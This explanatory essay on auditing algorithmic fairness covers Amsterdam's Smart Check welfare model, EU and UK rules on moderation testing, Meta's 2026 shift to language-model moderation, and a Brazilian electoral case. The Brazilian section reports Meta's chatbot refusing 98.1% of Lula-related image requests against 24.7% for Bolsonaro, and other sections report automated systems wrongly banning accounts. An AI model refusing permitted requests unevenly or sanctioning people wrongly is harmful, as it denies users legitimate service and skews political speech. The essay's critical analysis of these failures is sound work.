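In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city had required that the model not discriminate, even unintentionally, and could not be certain that Smart Check met this requirement. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

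Like an equivalence test, the condition requires evidence that the model is fair instead of assuming it. But the city did not state how large a gap between groups it would tolerate, so no amount of data could have satisfied it.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city would have needed about 3,500 applicants of each sex to detect the difference between 9% and 11% with 80% power. At the pilot's pace, a year would have brought roughly 4,000 to 6,500 more applications, so the city could have got a fairly clear answer about the difference between the sexes. But each refinement would have produced a new model and restarted the count.

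The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had objected long before. Its main advice, in March 2022, was to stop. It argued that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control. These objections didn't depend on the first model's bias against migrants and men, which the team found two months later. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) also credits the council with valuable input on the design, and the city removed age and other features after hearing its criticism.

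Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, also recommended ending the project. He warned that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. A longer pilot would have helped detect bias against the larger of these groups but not the smallest. He also argued that the city had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk, a testable claim that the pilot supported.

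Others thought the city was holding the model to a higher standard than its staff. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, pointed out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, noted that stopping meant choosing to return to a biased process. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

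The case for stopping was strong even without proof of bias, because the model offered no clear improvement to justify the risk. With better testing, the city might have kept a more accurate model, but testing could not have resolved the objection that the city shouldn't profile applicants at all. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, said that what counts as justified profiling is a political question, and complained that the city had told the council about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. De Zwart suggested building a model to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, says the city won't use AI to evaluate applicants again.

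### What Amsterdam had that moderation auditors lack

Amsterdam's records gave each applicant's sex, age, nationality and parenthood, so nobody had to estimate them from language or dialect. Even public bodies rarely have such data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an audit of a model that the Dutch education agency had used to select students for checks. The auditors had to look for bias without data on demographic groups. Amsterdam's records were also limited, because nationality doesn't identify Dutch citizens whose parents were migrants, a group that the childcare scandal also harmed.

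The city could also have people check the model's flags, first without consequences and then in use. A platform has far too many flagged posts to check them all, but it could check a random sample from each group in the same two stages. The second stage matters because a model can pass the first and still fail, as Smart Check did. Both stages should also include a sample of unflagged cases, because checking only flagged cases shows little about what the model misses.

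Unlike the outsiders who audited Perspective and AutoMod, Amsterdam's testers reported to someone who could cancel the model. But no binding rule required the city to run such tests. Amnesty International (2023) criticised the Dutch government's safeguards for algorithms because all of them were voluntary for public bodies.

Outsiders could check the results without seeing anyone's records. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual data, so the journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned confusion matrices for eight ways of grouping applicants, on three datasets, before and after reweighting. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports describes this as the first such arrangement it knows of. A platform could offer the same access to its moderation records. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the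 city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain.

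## EU and UK rules for testing moderation systems

No binding rule required Amsterdam to test Smart Check before using it. EU law requires social media platforms to assess their moderation systems and publish error rates, and UK data protection law requires moderation to be fair. None of these rules limits how much error rates may differ between groups.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

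The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, has applied in full since February 2024. It puts extra duties on very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Six duties matter for a fairness audit:

- **Applying the terms (Article 14).** A platform must enforce its own rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights.
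- **Reasons (Article 17).** It must tell the people it sanctions which rule they broke, and whether software detected the post or made the decision.
- **Complaints (Article 20).** Users have at least six months to complain. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, which can't depend solely on automated means.
- **Risk assessment (Article 34).** Very large platforms must assess risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, every year. They must also do so before launching a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
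- **Independent audit (Article 37).** Very large platforms must pay an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the Act.
- **Error rates (Articles 15 and 42).** All but the smallest companies must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language.

Only the risk assessment has to come before a model starts sanctioning people, and the platform decides whether a launch is important enough to need one. Routine retraining probably isn't important enough. Platforms also run their own tests. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes running new software in shadow mode first, with people checking the results. X has people review a test sample item by item until the results meet "an acceptable standard of accuracy", but it doesn't specify that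 standard. Neither description mentions comparing results between groups.

Zornetta (2026) counts the yearly audit among the DSA's most significant innovations, because outsiders had long been unable to verify what platforms disclosed. But the auditor checks compliance with the Act, which doesn't require equal error rates, so passing the audit is weak evidence that a model treats groups equally.

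Platforms also have to send a record of each sanction to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the 630 million records that eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own reports. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its terms, but the database held only 170,000. X labelled nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it had made them almost instantly. Even complete records would not show how many sanctions were mistakes.

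Complaints reveal some mistakes. Users contested 165 million decisions in two years and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to European Commission figures reported by Agence Europe. Users can also go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews removals and account suspensions on six platforms, but few do. Meta received 491 decisions about Facebook from such bodies in the first half of 2025, and 295 of them went against it.

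### What platforms must publish about errors

The DSA does not define "accuracy". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now requires reports on automated moderation to give its accuracy, precision and recall (the true positive rate). Very large platforms have used the regulation's templates since July 2025 and report every six months, within two months of each period's end.

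Taken together, the three figures can show more than they seem to. In the original moderation example, the model was 93.5% accurate for group A, with 64% precision and 80% recall. For every violation, it made 0.2 misses and 0.45 wrongful flags (0.8 × 0.36/0.64), or 0.65 errors. Since 6.5% of all its decisions were errors, violations must have made up 10% of the posts. In general,

**base rate = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]**

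Wrongful flags were then 4.5% of all posts, which gives a false positive rate of 5%. So if a platform measured all three figures on the same random sample of posts in each language, and reported them to enough decimal places, anyone could check whether equalised odds held between languages.

The figures published so far don't allow this. The first three columns come from Trujillo and colleagues, and the last applies the formula:

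| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 2% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | about 145% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
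| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

Snapchat's three figures can't describe the same set of posts, because they would imply that 145% of the posts broke the rules. TikTok's figures would mean that nearly everything it tested broke the rules, and that it wrongly flagged more than 40% of the rest. More likely, TikTok's "recall" measures something else. Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, which is the same as its recall figure. That percentage measures the share of violations handled by software alone, and leaves out violations that nobody found. YouTube's 0.15% would mean that its software misses almost all violations, so it probably also uses an unusual definition.

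The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The paper gives contradictory information about LinkedIn. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts, or can't because of the type of content. This is a fair explanation for pictures, which the regulation excludes from the language figures anyway, but it is less convincing for speech and text, since ordinary software detected the language of about nine in ten clips in the MTikGuard audit.

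The regulation also says that platforms should, "where possible", describe how their error indicators vary between other groups, such as demographic categories. It lists the false positive rate as a suitable indicator. A platform that omits this breakdown can say that it wasn't possible.

### Facebook's error figures by language

Meta's report for January to June 2025 was Facebook's last before the new templates. It has since published two more, the latest covering the first half of 2026, but the older one is a useful example because it explains how Meta defined an error. Software made 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU during those six months. For each language, Meta gives the "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. The count stops one month after the reporting period. The table shows half of the 24 languages, with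 the number of reviewers for each across Facebook and Instagram:

| Language | Overturn rate | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 |
| Italian | 23.1% | 343 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 3,045 |
| Dutch | 20.3% | 111 |
| German | 18.5% | 635 |
| French | 15.7% | 606 |
| English | 10.7% | 310 |
| Polish | 9.7% | 135 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 3 |
| Irish | 6.3% | 0 |
| Romanian | 6.0% | 84 |
| Slovenian | 5.9% | 13 |

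The share of Facebook's automated removals that Meta overturns is four times as high in Maltese as in Slovenian. This doesn't show that the software is wrong four times as often, because a wrongful removal is counted only if Meta puts the post back. If 20% of automated removals were wrong in each of two languages, and Meta reversed 90% of the mistakes in one and 30% in the other, the overturn rates would be 18% and 6% despite the equal error rates.

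The staffing figures suggest that a low overturn rate could mean few people were available to notice mistakes. The rate averages 16.9% in the eight languages with more than 100 reviewers, compared with 10.6% in the other sixteen. Irish has no dedicated reviewers and one of the lowest rates. This is only a correlation, and Maltese is a clear exception.

The mix of violations also affects a language's overturn rate. Across all of Facebook's EU removals, by software and by people, posts restored after a complaint equalled about 1% of removals for spam and 9% for sexual solicitation and explicit language, though some complaints concerned earlier removals. A language with a lot of spam would therefore tend to have a low overturn rate.

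Meta calls the rate a "directionally approximate" indicator, because it sometimes restores posts it was right to remove and doesn't restore every post it removed by mistake. It also reports a combined rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram, which is lower than the rate for any single language on Facebook. Meta doesn't explain the difference, but the language figures cover only unpaid posts, while the combined rate probably also covers accounts and adverts.

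The only fairness criterion anyone can even roughly test with these figures is predictive parity. If Meta restored every wrongly removed post and no others, precision would be 94.1% for Slovenian and 75.3% for Maltese. The other criteria need numbers that the report lacks:

- Demographic parity needs the number of posts and the number of removals in each language.
- Equal false positive rates need the number of innocent posts in each language.
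- Equal true positive rates need an estimate of the violations that Facebook missed.
- Equalised odds needs both error rates, so it can't be tested either.
- Calibration needs the software's scores, and individual fairness needs decisions on similar posts.

Without the number of removals in each language, nobody can calculate a confidence interval. The Maltese rate could rest on a handful of posts.

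The new template should have fixed part of this by having platforms report precision directly. Facebook reported 96% for the second half of 2025, about what a 4% overturn rate would imply. Meta may still be counting only reversed decisions as errors, though the match could be a coincidence.

### Criticism and the platforms' replies

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Max Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks the DSA requires platforms to report the wrong numbers. He separates counts of what a system did from measurements of whether it was right, which require someone to check a sample of its decisions. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that more removals were wrong, but not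 how many, because some people and groups are more likely to appeal than others.

Davy calls the accuracy figures published under the DSA so far "essentially meaningless", and the table above supports him. The Commission's reporting templates do ask for precision and recall, contrary to his claim that the rules leave them out. But the templates don't prescribe a sample or formula, and they don't require equivalent figures for decisions made by people.

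In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook asked it to publish precision and recall. The company replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally. Ambiguity isn't a good reason to withhold the measures, because a platform can also report how often its reviewers disagree. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced worldwide precision data for the first time, but a worldwide figure can't show whether one language fares worse than another.

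Davy notes that the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group and the Integrity Institute have asked platforms to support the claims in their risk assessments with quantitative evidence. Asking for such evidence may be the most promising route to a fairness test, because the assessments already have to cover discrimination.

### The AI Act and biased training data

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to addressing label bias. Article 10 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be as free of errors as possible, and the duty extends to how people labelled them. Developers' technical documentation must also cover accuracy for the specific groups on which the system will be used.

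The Act doesn't specify how to look for bias. Ceccon and colleagues complain that this is "completely undefined" in practice, and offer their data bias profiles as a start.

Annex III lists most high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It also covers eligibility for public benefits, so a welfare model like Smart Check would probably count. Social media moderation isn't listed, so a moderation model would be high-risk only if a company also used it for a listed purpose, such as suspending couriers who find work through an app. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, which could affect borderline cases like the courier example.

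Even for listed uses, the duty doesn't apply until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reports that amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it from 2 August 2026.

### Access to sensitive data

An auditor who wants to compare error rates by race or religion needs data whose use is restricted by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The restriction also covers data on health, sexual orientation and a few other characteristics. Using data on language, sex, age or nationality requires only an ordinary legal basis. Estimating authors' race from their dialect, as researchers did with Twitter data, would probably fall under the restriction.

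The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems process restricted data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. They had to keep the data secure, not pass them on, and delete them once they had corrected the bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendments extend this legal basis. The Commission had proposed extending it to organisations that use AI systems, and to systems that aren't high-risk. If the final text has the same scope, a platform can rely on this legal basis to audit a moderation model.

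The UK already has a comparable rule. Its Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, but not to make decisions about particular individuals. This permits an audit but seems to rule out the equalised-odds adjustment, which uses the person's group in every decision. None of these permissions requires platforms to collect the data or users to provide it.

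### UK guidance and the missing numbers

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its guidance on content moderation that platforms' systems must "produce unbiased, consistent outputs", and that any technology they use must be accurate enough and avoid discrimination. Platforms should check regularly for accuracy and bias, and could also audit moderators' decisions. The ICO links this to the fairness principle in data protection law, which forbids using personal information in ways that have unjustified adverse effects on people. The word "unjustified" leaves room for argument about which differences are acceptable.

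The table compares how specific the three sets of rules are:

| | Fairness criterion | Largest permitted gap | Groups to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | None, but platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall | None | Official EU languages; demographic groups "where possible" |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | None | None | Groups on which the system will be used, not named |
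| ICO guidance | None | None | None |

Leaving the criterion open has some merit, since the right one depends on the sanction and some criteria conflict. The missing tolerance is harder to defend, because an equivalence test requires one. The choice of groups matters just as much. A platform could fill in every required field of the DSA template without revealing a gap between standard English and a dialect, because both count as English.

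## Meta in 2026: automated enforcement and proof of equal treatment

In 2026 Meta handed much of its human reviewers' work to language models and defended the change by citing an average error figure. In October a Brazilian court ordered Meta to prove that it treated two presidential candidates equally, which goes further than EU and UK rules.

### From reviewers to language models

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would roll out more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that language models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of the work for some types of violation by the end of the year. According to figures Meta gave the newspaper, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

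Some employees warned that the change was too fast and had too little oversight. Others told the Guardian in November that layoffs had cut some groups by half or two-thirds, leaving "skeleton teams", according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). They also said the automated tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English. If that is right, some language groups bear more of the errors than others, but the employees gave no error figures.

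Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. These counts are weak evidence about error rates because they depend on which cases reach the group. Meta denied political bias and said users can appeal.

### Wrongful bans and automated appeals

Appeals may offer less protection than they used to, because Meta has also given AI a larger part in deciding them. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several cases from the New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. It rejected Hanson's appeal a week later and told her she could not ask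 for another review.

Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, had her accounts hacked and then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents and complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

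Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, cited the 13% and 10% figures in reply and said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. That is a fair defence of the new models, but the 13% figure compares them with human reviewers. It doesn't show whether they are better or worse than the older software, which already made most of Facebook's removals in the EU.

Automated appeals also make the "overturn rate" that Meta has published in the EU a less reliable measure of mistakes. If the appeals model misreads a dialect in the same way as the model that removed the posts, Meta will restore fewer of them, and the rate will fall even though just as many removals were wrong.

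### What a 13% fall in errors leaves open

An average can improve while one group does much worse. Take 100,000 decisions, 90,000 of them about a large group and 10,000 about a small one:

| | Errors by reviewers | Errors by models | Change | Error rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 900 | 700 | −22% | 1.0% to 0.8% |
| Small group | 100 | 170 | +70% | 1.0% to 1.7% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 870 | −13% | 1.0% to 0.9% |

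The reviewers treated the two groups equally, but the models make errors more than twice as often about the small group. The smaller the group, the easier it is to miss such a change. If a group accounts for 2% of all errors, its errors can rise by 85% while everyone else's fall by 15%, and the average fall will still be 13%.

Meta's published statements also don't make clear whether its error count includes missed violations or only wrongful removals. If it includes both, Meta's models could make fewer mistakes overall and still punish more innocent people. Suppose reviewers catch 400 of 500 violations and wrongly remove 100 innocent posts, which makes 200 errors. A model that catches 10% more violations finds 440 and misses 60. If it also makes 13% fewer errors, it makes 174 in total, and 114 of those are wrongful removals, up from 100. If Meta counts only wrongful removals as errors, then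 wrongful removals fell by 13%.

Someone also had to label the test cases, and biased labels would favour a model that shares the bias, as in the Twitter datasets.

Meta could check for the problem in the table with fairly little labelling. It would need about 4,300 labelled cases from the small group under each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.7%, according to Singh and colleagues' sample-size formula. That sample is small for a company that removes millions of posts, though it would be large for an outside researcher.

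### Group tests inside the company

Meta researchers looked for this kind of gap in mid-2019, when Instagram was planning new rules for disabling accounts automatically. They found that under the new rules, US users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than those whose activity suggested they were white. Olivia Solon reported the findings for NBC News in July 2020, in *Facebook ignored racial bias research, employees say*.

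According to the employees who spoke to Solon, managers told the researchers not to share the result and to stop studying racial bias in the account removal system. Instagram then launched a slightly different version of the rules and didn't let the researchers test it. Facebook, now Meta, replied that the research method was flawed.

The method had limits. The researchers inferred race from behaviour, and a 50% gap in how often accounts are disabled violates demographic parity but doesn't show how many of those accounts had broken the rules. The obvious next step was to have people review a sample of flagged accounts from each group to separate wrongful bans from deserved ones. Stopping the research left the share of wrongful bans in each group unknown.

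A year later, a team at the company published a method that could have answered it. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), by Bakalar and colleagues, separates questions about what a system should aim for from whether it achieves that aim in practice. Sam Corbett-Davies and Manish Raghavan, who had worked on the COMPAS dispute and the impossibility theorem, were co-authors. The paper proposes testing human labellers and models separately for each relevant group, because otherwise a model that perfectly copies biased labels will pass.

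A test of labellers needs a smaller set of cases with more trustworthy labels. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can then split the labellers' errors into two parts. With *z* as the function that converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve,

sensitivity = *z*(true positive rate) − *z*(false positive rate)

strictness = [*z*(true positive rate) + *z*(false positive rate)] / 2

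Suppose labellers catch 80% of group A's violations and wrongly mark 5% of its innocent posts, while for group B the figures are 90% and 11.4%. Sensitivity is about 2.5 for both groups, so the labellers can tell violations from innocent posts equally well in both. Strictness is −0.40 for A and 0.04 for B, so they need less evidence before they mark a post from B. Clearer guidelines might correct this difference in strictness. If sensitivity were lower for B, the company would need labellers who understand B's posts better.

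Little is known about whether Meta ran such tests on its 2026 systems before launch. Its public statements describe tests in which the models beat human reviewers on average, but it does not appear to have published results by race, dialect, language or any other group. Wallace cites an October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms have disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them. Meta may have compared groups privately, since it has the data and a published method. Its next EU transparency report, due by the end of February 2027, should include accuracy by language, but only for models that are already sanctioning people.

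### The Brazilian case

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva faced Senator Flávio Bolsonaro in a runoff on 25 October 2026. On 10 October, Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) that Meta was using biased algorithms and AI restrictions to favour Bolsonaro. The campaign said Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also said Meta's automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in comments about Bolsonaro.

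A TSE rule from 2026 bars AI systems from favouring or disfavouring candidates. On 15 October, Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally, on pain of a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Some press reports attribute 17 measures to Meta, but according to TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), which contains the later ruling, these were the court's own orders. Macia (2026), in *Meta presta informações ao TSE e nega descumprimento de decisão*, sets several of them beside Meta's replies:

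| The court's order | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Don't reduce the distribution of either candidate's content, except under existing platform policies, electoral rules or court decisions | A technical note attests that both candidates' content gets equal treatment |
| Remove only officially registered campaign accounts from recommendations | Posts published jointly by a candidate and someone else are also excluded, because each is technically a single post |
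| Don't block a campaign's advertising account without prior human review, and report any automatic block within two hours | A person reviews any automatic block within two hours |
| Don't carry adverts for or against the candidates from anyone but the campaigns | A list now limits political adverts to officially registered candidates and parties |

The third reply does not meet the order's requirement for a review before the block, because the review within two hours comes after it.

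Bellizze had rejected Meta's first attempt at proof. Some documents were in a foreign language, the logs used US Pacific time, and Meta hadn't separated court-ordered removals from voluntary ones. On 19 October he gave the company another 24 hours and raised the possible fine to a million reais a day. The replies in the table came the next day, when Meta denied having disobeyed the court.

Meta said that unrelated technical faults had caused the incidents. ABC News' *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (2026) lists some of them, including a fault that froze view counts on Instagram videos in more than 100 countries. Meta didn't explain why its systems had recommended Bolsonaro's Instagram and WhatsApp channels, which electoral rules forbid. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported leaked messages in which employees acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been unable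 to promote certain posts, though engineers blamed system failures.

Brazil's electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta had not fully complied and asked for a fine (Macia, 2026, *MPE diz ao TSE que Meta descumpriu ordem sobre isonomia*). They argued that the errors differed by candidate and that this undermined the technical explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Lula won the runoff with 51.8% of valid votes.

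On 10 November the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais, about $1.5 million. *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens* (Macia, 2026) reports that Bellizze justified the fine by saying Meta had answered late and incompletely, replaced court deadlines with its own, and made generic statements that were hard to check. He found no proof that Meta had acted deliberately, and rejected a request to punish it for contempt. He recognised that the company had taken steps to reduce the difference in treatment, but held that it had not shown identical treatment.

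The court therefore fined Meta for failing to comply with orders, and the ruling doesn't establish that Meta's systems favoured Bolsonaro. Lula's campaign filed a type of complaint that follows a summary procedure and doesn't allow expert evidence, so the court could hardly have settled that question. According to Agência Brasil's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (2026), the court will continue to investigate. But it has already decided this complaint, granting it in part, so a finding on deliberate bias would probably need a separate case. Federal prosecutors have also brought a civil suit against Meta over blocked and restricted accounts.

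### What the evidence could prove

Meta's technical explanation is an answer to the charge of intent. It doesn't answer the charge of unequal treatment, because a software fault can restrict one candidate more than the other without anyone wanting it to. None of the fairness criteria depends on intent, and each side's evidence bears on a different one:

| Evidence | Closest criterion | What was missing |
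|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of the two candidates' reach | Demographic parity | How far each candidate's posts would have spread without restrictions |
| The prosecutors' argument that errors differed by candidate | Equalised odds | The number of permitted and forbidden posts and adverts from each campaign |
| Meta's assurance that the same rules apply to everyone | Individual fairness | Tests in which only the candidate changes |

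Meta objected to outside comparisons of reach because they left out repeated video views and differences between the campaigns' online strategies. That objection is sound, for the same reason that unequal flag rates don't prove bias when base rates differ. But identical rules can have unequal effects. If one campaign published more posts jointly with supporters, excluding all such posts from recommendations would reduce that campaign's reach more.

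According to data that Meta gave the court, its chatbot, Meta AI, refused 98.1% of image requests related to Lula and 24.7% of those supporting Bolsonaro. Refusal rates directly measure only demographic parity, but these are hard to reconcile with equalised odds. If the tool should have refused all the requests, the figures are true positive rates, and if it should have allowed them all, they are false positive rates. The gap is 73 points in both cases. The error rates could be equal for both groups only if at least 97% of the Lula requests broke the rules and no more than about a quarter of the Bolsonaro requests did.

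Meta blamed a loophole involving common first names combined with candidates' electoral numbers, and said the difference lasted about a day. A swap test would have been more informative than either side's evidence. Meta or the court could have submitted the same image requests with only the candidate's name and number changed, and run the mistranslated comments through the translator with "Lula" in place of "Flávio".

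Bellizze's demand resembled an equivalence test because it put the burden of proof on Meta. But as in Amsterdam, nobody had said how large a difference was tolerable, and no company could prove identical treatment across every post, advert and image. The court also kept the technical documents on Meta's algorithms secret, so outsiders can't check the note that much of Meta's defence relied on.

### Two candidates are not two populations

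The fairness criteria compare rates across many people, but Lula and Bolsonaro are two people with a handful of accounts. One fault can affect every post from an account, so a thousand restricted posts might result from a single error. A confidence interval that treated them as a thousand independent errors would be far too narrow.

Angelo Longo Ferraro, a lawyer for Lula's campaign, argued that the errors formed a pattern because they had all hurt the same side. If each fault were independent and equally likely to hurt either candidate, three faults would all hurt the same one 25% of the time, and six would 3% of the time. Supporting his argument therefore takes at least six separate faults, chosen before anyone knew whom they had hurt, because a campaign naturally collects the faults that hurt its own side. Bolsonaro's campaign also had complaints.

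Timing also matters more for a candidate. Blocking an advertising account for one day barely affects a yearly error rate, but it can do real damage in the week before a vote. Similarly, in the United States on 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings protest coalition for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. *Meta Oversight Board Flags 2 Election Errors* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the Board cited recurring failures in both countries.

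Some remedies work better for two rival campaigns than for two populations. Levelling down is less objectionable, because removing both campaigns from recommendations leaves neither with an advantage, although voters see less from both. Meta can also have a person check every block on the two campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, which it could not do for everyone who writes in a particular dialect.

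Lula's complaint covered posts by his supporters as well as his own. Supporters are a population, so Meta could test whether it wrongly restricts posts by Lula's supporters more often than posts by Bolsonaro's supporters, using the same samples and error rates as for any other two groups. But supporters aren't registered with the electoral court, so Meta would first have to infer people's politics from their posts.
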